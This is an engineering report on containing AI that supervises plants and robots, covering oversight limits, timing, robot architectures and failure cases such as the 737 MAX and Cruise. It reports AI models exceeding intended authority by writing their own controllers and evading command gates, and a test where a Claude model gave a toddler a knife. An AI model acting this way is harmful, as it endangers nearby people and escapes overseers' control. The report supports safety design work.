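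### What nine agencies recommend

Government advice relies heavily on human oversight. In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the US, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance sorts AI uses by their level in the plant.

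| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Spotting early signs of equipment faults and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
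| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data for threats |

The table has no entry for an AI that writes setpoints to a running plant, although Google had been using one for seven years. Its examples also break the rule that learned components belong in slow layers. Small predictive models appear at level 1, next to the fast loop, while language models typically stay in the business networks, where they may work on exported data without issuing commands. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can invent plausible but false information.

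In section 2.4, on integrating AI with existing equipment, the agencies advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls without a human in the loop. They also want a failsafe that returns every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation. They prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant's network.

In Section 4.1, on monitoring, the agencies recommend caution with AI that directly influences control, since "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where an AI is changing control logic, they advise companies to use safety thresholds or independent sensors to create points at which a person steps in. They also advise logging the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from decisions made by people and other machines. The agencies doubt whether current tools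 for explaining AI decisions, including those made by language models, are good enough for this setting.

According to Section 4.2, AI systems should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. An AI creates new ways for a plant to fail, so safety procedures have to cover these failures and explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Google's system and the one at Yokkaichi can both hand control back in this way.

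The advice is voluntary, and none of these three sections specifies how much time a person needs. An engineer who studies one proposal a day and an operator who clicks "accept" every five minutes could therefore both count as keeping a human in the loop.

### Checking 288 proposals a day

An AI that acts every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. If an operator spent two minutes reading, judging and entering each one, the work would take 9.6 hours. As a rough comparison, the alarm management standard ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the most a person can manage. Even without any plant alarms, the AI's proposals would nearly reach that maximum. Each proposal may contain a dozen values, which are harder to judge than a single alarm.

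Reviewing only a sample of the AI's proposals reduces the work but misses gradual changes. Nine small increases used up the reacting tank's cooling reserve. Someone who checked a random tenth of the proposals would have a 61% chance of seeing at least one of those increases, and would probably approve it.

People also check less carefully when a machine is usually right. This tendency, called automation bias, leads them to miss problems that the machine doesn't report and to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, these participants responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without one. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in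 a review that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the underlying problem. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Manual skills fade without practice, but the operator has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual. And if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the operator can't check in real time that each decision is right.

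The plant in Yokkaichi illustrates several of these difficulties. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of staff recalls that operators phoned during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They already had a way to stop it, but the unfamiliar behaviour left them unsure whether they should. They later became comfortable with it, and one employee put its reliability at 100%. Their trust may be justified, but it also makes them less likely to call about the next unusual valve movement. Staff there also want to learn from the AI's unexpected moves, which is sensible but means that an odd command no longer looks like a fault to them.

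The six months of review before the AI took control made better use of the operators' attention, because the review had an end date, the AI was new enough to invite suspicion, and every rejected proposal could lead to a correction.

### Time to detect, act and come to harm

Whether someone can step in after a bad command depends on the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the harm it will cause if nothing stops it. Detection and response together have to fit inside it:

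$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{act}}$ covers the time needed to diagnose the problem, correct it and wait for the plant to respond. The condition does not include the interval between the AI's commands. That interval matters only if the system holds each command until someone approves it, or if it takes several commands to cause the harm.

Three of the tanks from earlier sections show how little an operator can learn from the interval. Time in each row of the table is measured from the start of the trouble, which is when the AI raises the gain too far, the cooling water warms up, or the AI sets the inflow higher than the outflow.

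| Example | AI acts | Alarm sounds | Limit reached | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain too high, tank at 95 °C | Once a day | 8 min (swings reach 1 K) | 14 min | 6 min |
| Reacting tank short of cooling | Every 5 min | 51 s (1 K above setpoint) | 5 min 8 s | 4 min 17 s |
| Inflow exceeds outflow | Every 5 min | 20 min (20 litres too many) | 10 h | 9 h 40 min |

The operator has six minutes to respond to the AI that acts once a day and almost ten hours to respond to the one that acts every five minutes. In the reacting tank, even the four minutes overstate the time available, because the alarm sounds just as restoring the normal cooling water stops being enough. The time to act has to be measured to the last moment when the available remedy still works, which can be well before the limit is reached.

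*Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, suggests assuming that an operator will fail one time in ten, given a clear alarm, a simple and well-documented action, and ten minutes to respond. Only the overfilling tank gives an operator that much time. Diagnosing a learned component is also seldom a simple, well-documented action, because the operator first has to decide whether the command is a mistake or an improvement nobody thought of.

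A better alarm can give operators more time to intervene than slowing the AI does. In the reacting tank, an alarm set to sound when the cooling valve is 80% open would go off at the fifth of the nine setpoint increases, at least 20 minutes before the runaway begins. At that point, the operator only has to lower the setpoint. This works because the harm builds up over several commands and someone knew in advance which reserve to watch.

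Holding commands for approval gives a person the whole interval between decisions to think, but few AIs in use leave much time. The buildings' AI had to make each decision within a minute of reading the sensors, while the data were fresh, and it produced another four minutes later. A simulation check can use those minutes far more fully than a person can. Plants where harm can occur in less than about ten minutes need protection that acts without waiting for a person.

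## Do modern robots keep a deterministic fast loop?

Modern robots usually keep a deterministic fast loop only at the level of individual motors, and in many new designs everything above that is learned. A large model interprets the scene and the task a few times a second, and a smaller neural network turns the result into movement tens or hundreds of times a second. This arrangement, called a dual-system model, resembles an AI supervising a chemical plant, but the faster part is also learned, and designers split the work because large models take too long to compute.

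### Which layers are learned

The large part is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text. The smaller part is a policy, a network that maps sensor readings to actions. Together they form a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Helix*, an article by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a VLM with 7 billion parameters above a policy with 80 million. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 model for humanoids also combines a VLM with a policy. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) gives rates for two research systems, Hume and FiS-VLA.

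| System | Large model | Action policy | Whole-body controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | Learned, 7–9 times a second | Learned, 200 times a second | Not part of the model |
| Helix 02 | Learned | Learned, 200 times a second | Learned, 1,000 times a second |
| GR00T N1 | Learned, 10 times a second | Learned | Not part of the model |
| Hume | Learned, 4 times a second | Learned, 90 times a second | Not part of the model |
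| FiS-VLA | Learned, about 5.5 times a second | Learned, about 22 times a second | Not part of the model |

The original Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor that also walks and balances. Its lowest layer, System 0, is a 10-million-parameter network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained it entirely in simulation to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement. Helix 02 has the three layers of a conventional robot, and its bottom layer runs at the usual speed, but all three are learned.

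Figure made this change because walking and grasping are hard to separate. Lifting an object shifts the robot's balance, and each step changes what it can reach. Conventional humanoids use a separate controller for each task and hand-written rules to switch between them, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself and only then reaches. With the new layer, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without help, in 61 actions over four minutes. Figure writes that System 0 keeps every motion safe and stable, but supports this with demonstrations rather than a proof or a failure rate.

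The electronics that regulate the current in each motor normally remain fixed, as do any limits on joint angle, speed and force. System 0 may also be deterministic in the narrow sense that a trained network can give the same output whenever it gets the same input. But engineers can't calculate its stability from a few equations, as they can for a simple controller, and no set of tests covers every posture, load and floor.

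### A split made for computing speed

Figure explains the split as a compromise between large models, which handle many tasks but run slowly, and small policies, which run quickly but handle few. *UniFS* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large VLA working alone produces 5–10 actions a second, whereas stable control in a changing environment requires more than 50. Dual systems typically run the large model 1–5 times a second and the small one 20–50 times.

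These ratios compare how often two programs run, so they don't show timescale separation, which requires the robot to settle between commands. Helix's policy acts about 25 times for each update from the VLM, which arrives roughly every 125 milliseconds. Suppose the arm approaches a new target with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. When the next update arrives, the arm has covered only 71% of the distance. The update interval is then 1.25 times the arm's time constant, far below the minimum ratio of 4 that process engineers recommend.

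Helix can still be stable, because Figure trains the two networks together and the policy can learn to work with guidance that keeps changing. Any stability comes from that training, and the theorems about slow commands don't apply.

The two networks also communicate in a form that a gate can't easily check. The heated tank's AI outputs a temperature, which a fixed program can compare with 95 °C. Helix's VLM outputs a long list of numbers, called a latent vector, whose meaning develops as the two networks are trained. A program could limit the size of those numbers, but nobody knows which values would make the robot drop a glass.

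### Acting on an old view

A large model's guidance is already out of date when it arrives, because the world has changed since the camera took the picture. The robot then uses that guidance until the next arrives. If the model takes a time $L$ to compute and starts again as soon as it finishes, the guidance in use is always between $L$ and $2L$ old.

Consider a robot that moves at 1 m/s with a model that takes one second. At time zero, the camera sees a person 4 metres ahead who is walking towards the robot, also at 1 m/s. The model concludes that the robot has room to go straight on. The gap shrinks as

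$$d(t) = 4 - 2t.$$

The guidance arrives after one second, when the gap is 2 metres. The next guidance comes from a picture taken at that moment and arrives after two seconds, when the gap is zero.

The robot can still avoid the collision if its fast loop detects the person and is allowed to override the guidance. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it stops in half a second, during which the robot covers 0.25 metres and the person 0.5. If the fast loop takes a twentieth of a second to react, the gap closes by another 0.1 metres, so the loop has to start reacting while the gap is at least 0.85 metres. A fixed obstacle detector can meet this condition, and engineers can check that it does. A learned policy may meet it too, but only if it has learned to give the person priority over the guidance.

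Figure prepares its policy for outdated guidance by delaying the VLM's input during training by as much as the VLM lags in operation. This should help with the usual delay, but it doesn't ensure that the policy can handle an unusually long one, such as a delay caused by an overloaded computer.

Many tests hide the problem because the simulator pauses while the model computes. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners*, built a navigation test in which pedestrians can keep walking during that time. Every method they tested did worse when the simulator did not pause.

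Hu and colleagues also reduced the delay in the guidance. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and its internal state indicates a direction well before the answer is complete. Passing these internal states to the fast planner as they appear cut the delay per update from 0.788 to 0.185 seconds, so a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 19 centimetres during the delay instead of 79. Success rates were 10 points higher than when the planner waited for the finished answer.

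This improvement makes containment harder. A gate can read and block a finished answer, such as an instruction to move forward 75 centimetres. With streaming, the robot starts to act before the instruction is complete, using internal states that have no agreed meaning. Alhazmi's chemical plant instead holds each command until a simulation has checked it. A plant can usually wait that long, but for a robot moving at 1 m/s, every second of checking makes the guidance another metre out of date.

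### When the slow step costs no more than the fast one

Zhang studied when a robot should call its slow module at all. A call is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the task exceeds the cost of the call. If the fast policy gets into trouble at a constant rate $\pi$ per step, and stays in trouble until the next call, the best interval between calls is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c_{\text{slow}}}{w_{\text{fail}}\,\pi}},$$

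where $c_{\text{slow}}$ is the cost of a call and $w_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of failure. Cheaper calls and more frequent trouble both favour calling more often. Nothing in the formula favours a long interval for safety's sake.

On one graphics card, FiS-VLA's "slow" module took 52 milliseconds to refresh its guidance, slightly less than the 55 milliseconds its fast module took to produce one action. The slow module runs only once every four actions because FiS-VLA's designers chose that rate by experiment. The same hardware could refresh the guidance before every action with about 1.6 times the computing time. If an engineer relied on this difference in update rates for safety, someone else could remove it by changing one number.

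In Zhang's tests of FiS-VLA, fresher guidance brought no measurable benefit, even over guidance that was eight actions old. But eight actions take less than half a second, and the tests used simulated tabletop tasks, where fewer things move than in a crowded corridor. Old guidance seems to cause problems mainly when the surroundings change while the model is computing.

In another of Zhang's experiments, the slow module made performance worse. A separate VLM, which used about one and a half times the resources of a fast action per call, could rewrite the fast policy's instructions during a task. These rewrites lowered the success rate from 58% to 43%. On a second set of tasks, they lowered it from 48% to 6%, and adding a step that undid unhelpful rewrites brought it back to 48%. As with the language models that supervised simulated plants, much of the benefit of a check came from cancelling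 interventions.

Sun and colleagues go further and remove the boundary between fast and slow modules inside the large vision-language model. Their system refreshes some of the model's layers at every step and others less often, and passes the results to the action policy at several levels, so there is no single slow command for a gate to intercept. This cut the average computing time from 36.5 to 17.8 milliseconds, with a 98.3% success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks.

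### Language models driving robots

General-purpose language models can now control robots without a specially trained policy. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that these models hold the top two places in its ranking of robot policies, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture. Nine of the top ten policies had come out in the previous three months.

The best results so far depend on the robot being able to wait for commands or having a faster controller underneath. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) calculated that setting a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models managed 0.2 to 0.4. Because this was 200 to 400 times too slow, the researchers paused the simulator between commands. Even then, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

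The models did much better when they steered a pretrained policy. Still, a robot arm's policy performed better alone than with a language model supervising it. The best supervisors reduced its performance only slightly, and they helped with tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself.

Berman and colleagues also let the models write a controller in Python. Several wrote one that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds. The model takes a long time to write such a program, but the program then runs at full speed, so limiting how often the model acts does not restrict what its code does in between. A slow AI that may write controllers has more authority than one that may only change gains, since it decides the whole structure of the fast loop.

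The same possibility exists in the test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and light industrial tasks. It had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

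| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Score, with credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The score measures whether the robot completed the task, so finding out how hard it hits things when it fails would take a different test.

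A small trial on a real two-armed robot suggests why designers may be reluctant to restrict these models. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts on the harder of two object-selection tests when it worked from camera images and controlled the movements. Conventional robot software succeeded in 30%. When GPT-6 Astra worked from text descriptions and could only choose from a list of predefined movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on the easier test. A list of tested movements is much easier to contain than free movement, but here it made the robot far less useful, although the text descriptions may account for part of the difference.

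### Keeping a classical planner

Some designers still put a VLM above a planner that people can analyse. *LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a wheeled robot that follows spoken-style instructions in simulated hospitals and warehouses. About every ten seconds, or when a user gives a new instruction, the VLM marks areas and people on the robot's map and adjusts the planner's parameters. The planner runs continuously and treats motion as a sum of forces, in which the goal pulls the robot and people and obstacles push it away. The robot completed 91.3% of its tasks.

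Chen and colleagues expect this split to preserve the safety of the classical planner. That depends on the parameters, because the VLM can change how strongly people repel the robot and how fast it may drive. Suppose the goal pulls with strength $g$, and a person at distance $d$ pushes back with strength $5w\,e^{-d/0.5}$, where $w$ is the weight the VLM sets for people and $d$ is in metres. If the robot creeps straight towards a standing person, it stops where the two forces balance:

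$$d^* = 0.5\,\ln\frac{5w}{g}.$$

In person-following mode, Chen and colleagues use $w = 2$ and $g = 0.5$, which gives a distance of 1.5 metres in this example. With $w = 0.2$ and $g = 1$, the distance is zero and the robot touches the person. The fast loop works correctly in both cases. At 1 m/s, the robot could travel ten metres before the VLM's next regular decision.

This design puts the approved values in the VLM's instructions, but no described mechanism forces the model to use them. In one of the five test tasks, the robot is even told to hurry and that it can ignore safety regulations and signs. A fixed gate could easily enforce limits on the values. To keep half a metre from a standing person, the formula requires $w/g$ to be at least 0.54, and a program can enforce that before each change takes effect. A faster robot or a moving person would need a larger margin for braking, which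 an engineer can also calculate because the planner's equations are known. No such calculation exists for a latent vector.

### Which containment claims survive

The four claims behind keeping AI in the slow loop fare very differently in the two designs.

| Claim | Fixed planner under the AI | Learned policy under the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot destabilise the fast loop | Holds for parameter ranges that engineers have checked | Rests on tests of the trained policy |
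| Its authority has a bound | A gate can limit every parameter | Fixed limits apply only to joints and motors |
| There is time to check its commands | Yes, if the old parameters stay safe meanwhile | Very little, because guidance ages during the check |
| The machine survives if the AI stops | The planner continues with its last parameters | Depends on which network stops |

Planner–tracker methods that certify a neural network's tracking error could in principle restore the stability claim for a learned fast loop, but only when the network and the machine are simple enough to search. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still lists certified robustness over a robot's whole trajectory among the field's main open problems.

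Both designs keep limits on joints and motors. These are useful because they cap how fast and how hard a robot can move, but they don't stop it from carrying out a harmful task within those limits. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested Claude models that almost always behaved safely when they answered written questions about everyday situations. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. Neither a stable fast loop nor a motor limit would prevent this, because a robot can carry a knife slowly, smoothly and well within its force limits.

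Designers can add a monitor that checks what the robot is doing, but then the monitor needs to be fast too. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with two learned parts. A smaller model checks camera frames and can stop the robot immediately. It passes unclear cases to a larger model that reasons for longer. In calm conditions the smaller model checks one frame a second, so a robot moving at 1 m/s travels a metre between checks. The benchmark sets the deadline for stopping at 0.2 seconds before harm becomes unavoidable, and if a hazard appears just after one frame, that deadline can pass before the next. While the larger model reasons, the robot keeps moving unless the smaller one detects immediate danger. Stopping the robot while it waits would be more cautious, but it would then halt for every false alarm.

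Stopping isn't always safe, either. If Helix's VLM crashed, its policy could continue with the last guidance in memory, much as the tank's controller holds its last setpoint, unless other software intervened. It is more serious if the fast network fails. In Berman and colleagues' simulation, a humanoid that received no commands collapsed. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stand still, but a legged one needs a working controller to stop safely. If that controller is learned, an emergency stop has to rely on the learned component, switch to a separate balance controller, or let the robot fall.

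## What do failures of other layered systems show?

Failures of other layered systems show that slow commands can defeat a fast layer that is working normally, and that a limit on each command is often the wrong limit. The four cases in this section each lacked a different protection: a limit on accumulated movement, a rule against moving after a collision, a safe way to reject a bad file, and a limit on the total change across many plants at once. The published evidence doesn't show that a bad decision by a learned component caused any of these failures, so they are better evidence about which limits a layered system needs than about how often an AI would test those limits.

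| Case | Slow command | Fast loop | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Automatic tilting of the tail's stabiliser | Pilots moving the elevator | None |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Choice of what to do after a collision | Steering, driving and braking | Networks that recognise people and vehicles; unclear whether a learned part made the error |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | New data file every five minutes | Software that handles each web request | A bot detector, which was not at fault |
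| European grid, 2019 | Power schedules that change on the hour | Reserves that correct the frequency within 30 seconds | None needed to explain it |

### Repeated trim on the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner has two controls at its tail for raising and lowering the nose. The horizontal stabiliser, a small wing, tilts slowly and sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. The elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser's rear edge, responds at once when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. Pilots use the elevator for quick corrections and then adjust the stabiliser so they don't have to keep holding the column.

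The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high relative to the airflow. Boeing compensated with flight software called MCAS. When a sensor reported a high angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees per activation at low speed. A full activation therefore took about nine seconds.

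A pilot could interrupt MCAS with a trim switch on the control wheel, but using the switch also reset it. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. It always moved the stabiliser by a further amount, whatever position the stabiliser was already in. If MCAS adds $a$ degrees each time and the pilots take back $b$, then after $N$ rounds the stabiliser is out of trim by

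$$N(a-b).$$

With $a = 2.5$ and $b = 2$, the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out after five rounds, as much as after one full uncorrected activation, and 5 degrees out after ten. The pilots can meanwhile hold the nose up with the elevator, but each round uses more of the elevator's travel, so this is another case of hidden saturation.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs how this happened on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right from take-off onwards, and MCAS used only the left. In about the last seven minutes, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots.

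For most of that time, the captain countered the automatic trim inputs. About a minute before the end of the flight, he handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to cancel the automatic ones. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull, but the aircraft still lost altitude and crashed into the Java Sea. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, also after a faulty sensor reading and repeated nose-down commands.

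The pilots' own corrections kept the cycle going, because each electric trim input reset MCAS. KNKT lists three ways out: cancelling each MCAS movement completely with long trim inputs, cutting power to the trim motor, or not using electric trim at all. Short inputs were dangerous because they reset MCAS without fully cancelling its movement. Long inputs were harder than they sound. MCAS moved the stabiliser at the faster of its two speeds, while the pilots' switches used the slower one once the flaps were up, so undoing nine seconds of MCAS meant holding the switch for more than nine seconds.

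Boeing had considered repeated activations during development. Its engineers and test pilots judged them no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would trim out each one. In the simulator, they tested an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees, the maximum at high speed, but never the full 2.5 degrees. Checking one activation at a time hid the danger, as checking one move at a time did in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant.

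Boeing also had to weaken an existing safeguard to make MCAS work. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. MCAS is supposed to trim nose-down while a pilot is pulling back, so Boeing made the software suspend that protection whenever MCAS was active.

The trim cut-out switches worked on the same aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault and repeated MCAS activations. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then switched off the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. When the captain briefly turned the motor back on, the nose-down commands resumed almost immediately.

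Boeing has since added three limits to MCAS, which the FAA describes:

- The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle rises above the threshold, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it.
- MCAS stops moving the stabiliser at a position that leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the aircraft.

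The sensor comparison would have prevented both crashes, since the readings differed by about 21 degrees in one and 59 in the other, but it protects only against faults that make the sensors disagree. The position limit protects the elevator's reserve whatever causes the bad commands, even something nobody anticipated, so it is the closest of the three to containment.

MCAS was a fixed program with no learned parts, but any component that is allowed to move something by increments can use up the same reserve. The case therefore strongly supports limiting an AI's total movement as well as each step. It is weaker evidence about how a fast loop would then respond, because the fast loop here was a person who was coping with several alarms at once and had received no training about MCAS. An automatic controller would not have become confused, but it would also have run out of elevator travel.

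### A wrong judgement after a collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, Smart Cities Dive reports. It then stopped, as Luu points out in notes on the investigation, before moving to a side lane at up to 7.7 miles per hour and dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

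Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises the main finding of the engineering firm Exponent, which examined the technical causes. Before the impact, the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. It then classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind the decision. The taxi did not detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and had its own position wrong.

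The slow command in this case was a choice of mode, made once and kept for the whole manoeuvre. The layer below drove the car to the side of the road, as commanded. Better tracking or more stable steering would not have helped, because the error was in choosing where to go. A lower speed limit would not have helped much either, since 7.7 miles per hour is already close to a jogging pace.

A remote operator could not have been expected to step in either. The movement lasted about three and a half seconds if the taxi accelerated evenly from rest to its top speed over those 20 feet.

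A limit requiring the car to stay still after any collision until an independent check showed that moving was safe would have stopped it. Such a rule works even if the car misjudges the type of collision, because staying still is the default. Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles is consistent with this. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company as saying that the software could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have remained stationary.

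After a collision, a car that moves needlessly can injure someone underneath it, which is worse than delaying other people by stopping needlessly. Designers would still understandably want a car to pull over after a minor bump, because a stopped car blocks traffic. Smart Cities Dive notes that Cruise had already drawn complaints about stranded vehicles and interference with emergency services.

It is unclear whether a learned component made the mistake. Driverless cars generally use neural networks to recognise people and vehicles, and that part worked before the impact. The recall attributes the faulty behaviour to a "Collision Detection Subsystem", without identifying it as learned or hand-written. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Exponent's analysis, an 86-page document with redactions that was part of an investigation Cruise commissioned (Koopman, 2024).

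The case therefore can't show that learned judgement is worse than programmed judgement. It does support the conclusion that a component with the authority to choose between modes can cause harm with one wrong choice, even if every mode is well designed and the fast loop executes the chosen one smoothly. An AI that supervises a plant has the same kind of authority if it is allowed to start a pump or an emergency procedure.

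### A file that crashed a network

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its proxy software inspects each request and passes it on. The software includes a machine-learning model that scores how likely a request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make each prediction. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and every machine in the network receives the new version quickly because bots change their tactics quickly.

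Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that listed a model's features was written to read from only one set of tables. After the change it also read from a second set, so the file of features it produced contained duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features and the proxy had reserved memory for 200, but the new file contained more than 200. The proxy's code checked the number but had no way to continue if the check failed, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites got error pages.

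An older version of the proxy, still in use for some customers, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots turned away real visitors. A wrong score that looks valid can go unnoticed for longer than a crash. A supervisor that sends a plausible but wrong setpoint is more like the older proxy.

The five-minute interval did not give the engineers time to intervene, and at first it made the problem harder to understand. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and some were bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. If half the database had changed and each query landed on a random part of it, the next two files would both be good one time in four, and the network would look healthy for ten minutes without anyone having fixed it. The engineers initially suspected an attack, and this seemed more likely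 because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down at the same time.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28. The engineers stopped generating new files at 14:24 and had distributed an older, working file by 14:30. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

The check against the limit of 200 detected the bad file, but the proxy then crashed. If it had kept the previous file instead, the network would have continued with slightly outdated bot detection. Engineers did this by hand three hours after the first errors. Keeping the last accepted command isn't always safe. In Rosenthal's distillation column, the targets that the gate fell back on had already drifted. Cloudflare's last good file, however, had been working minutes earlier. Sending each new file to a few machines first would also have contained the failure. Cloudflare now plans to check its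 own configuration files as strictly as customer input, and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network.

The faulty file belonged to a machine-learning model, but the model itself did not cause the outage. A hand-written list of blocked addresses, rebuilt by the same query, could have crashed the proxy in the same way.

The outage is still relevant to AI in slow loops, because a learned component depends on more than its trained network. Someone has to supply its data, format its output and deliver its updates, and each of those steps can send the fast loop something it can't handle. A gate should therefore sit right next to the fast loop, after all those steps. A check at the model's output would have missed this fault.

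### Hourly steps in the European grid

Power plants across continental Europe feed one connected grid that runs at 50 hertz. The frequency falls when plants generate less than people use, and rises when they generate more. In the fast loop, reserves automatically change their output in proportion to the frequency error. They can add or remove up to 3,000 megawatts, and reach that maximum within 30 seconds if the error is 0.2 hertz.

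The slow commands come from the electricity market. Traders used to buy and sell most power in one-hour blocks, each at a constant level, while demand rises and falls smoothly. ENTSO-E's *Report on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2019), from the association of Europe's grid operators, describes the effect on a typical morning. At the start of each hour many plants raise their output together, faster than demand is rising, and the frequency jumps. By the end of the hour demand has overtaken generation and the frequency has dropped.

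Suppose demand rises at a steady rate $R$, and plants produce the average demand for each block of length $T$. At the start of a block they produce too much by

$$\frac{RT}{2},$$

and at the end too little by the same amount. If demand rises by 8,000 megawatts an hour, hourly blocks are wrong by up to 4,000 megawatts and quarter-hourly blocks by up to 1,000. Real plants take some minutes to change their output, which softens the steps, but the proportion is roughly right. A slower schedule makes each step larger, because the same total change has to happen in fewer steps.

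These steps use up reserves that the grid needs for accidents. ENTSO-E plans for the sudden loss of two large plants, which would lower the frequency by up to 0.125 hertz. To keep the frequency above 49.8 hertz if that happens, it wants schedule changes to cause a deviation of no more than 0.075 hertz. A deviation of that size already uses 1,125 of the 3,000 megawatts in reserve. By early 2019, deviations of more than 0.1 hertz were occurring daily in winter.

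On 10 January 2019, a large evening change in power schedules coincided with an unrelated fault. A measurement on four power lines between Germany and Austria had frozen, causing a control system to hold the frequency about 0.03 hertz too low on average. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* describes such an offset as usually too small to threaten the grid by itself. At 21:00 the schedules changed by more than 2,000 megawatts in each of five control areas. Two minutes later the frequency had fallen to 49.808 hertz, the lowest since 2006. An automatic scheme in France disconnected up to 1,700 megawatts of industrial demand, which quickly restored the frequency. It had been more than 0.1 hertz off for 5 minutes and 9 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's technical investigation.

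Subtracting the offset leaves a deviation of about 0.16 hertz caused by the schedule change, more than twice ENTSO-E's target. If the schedule change had stayed within the target, the combined deviation would have been about 0.105 hertz, leaving almost half the reserve. ENTSO-E considered several ways to meet the target, including shorter trading blocks, limits on how fast plants may change output, and a cap on how much a whole market area may change from one block to the next.

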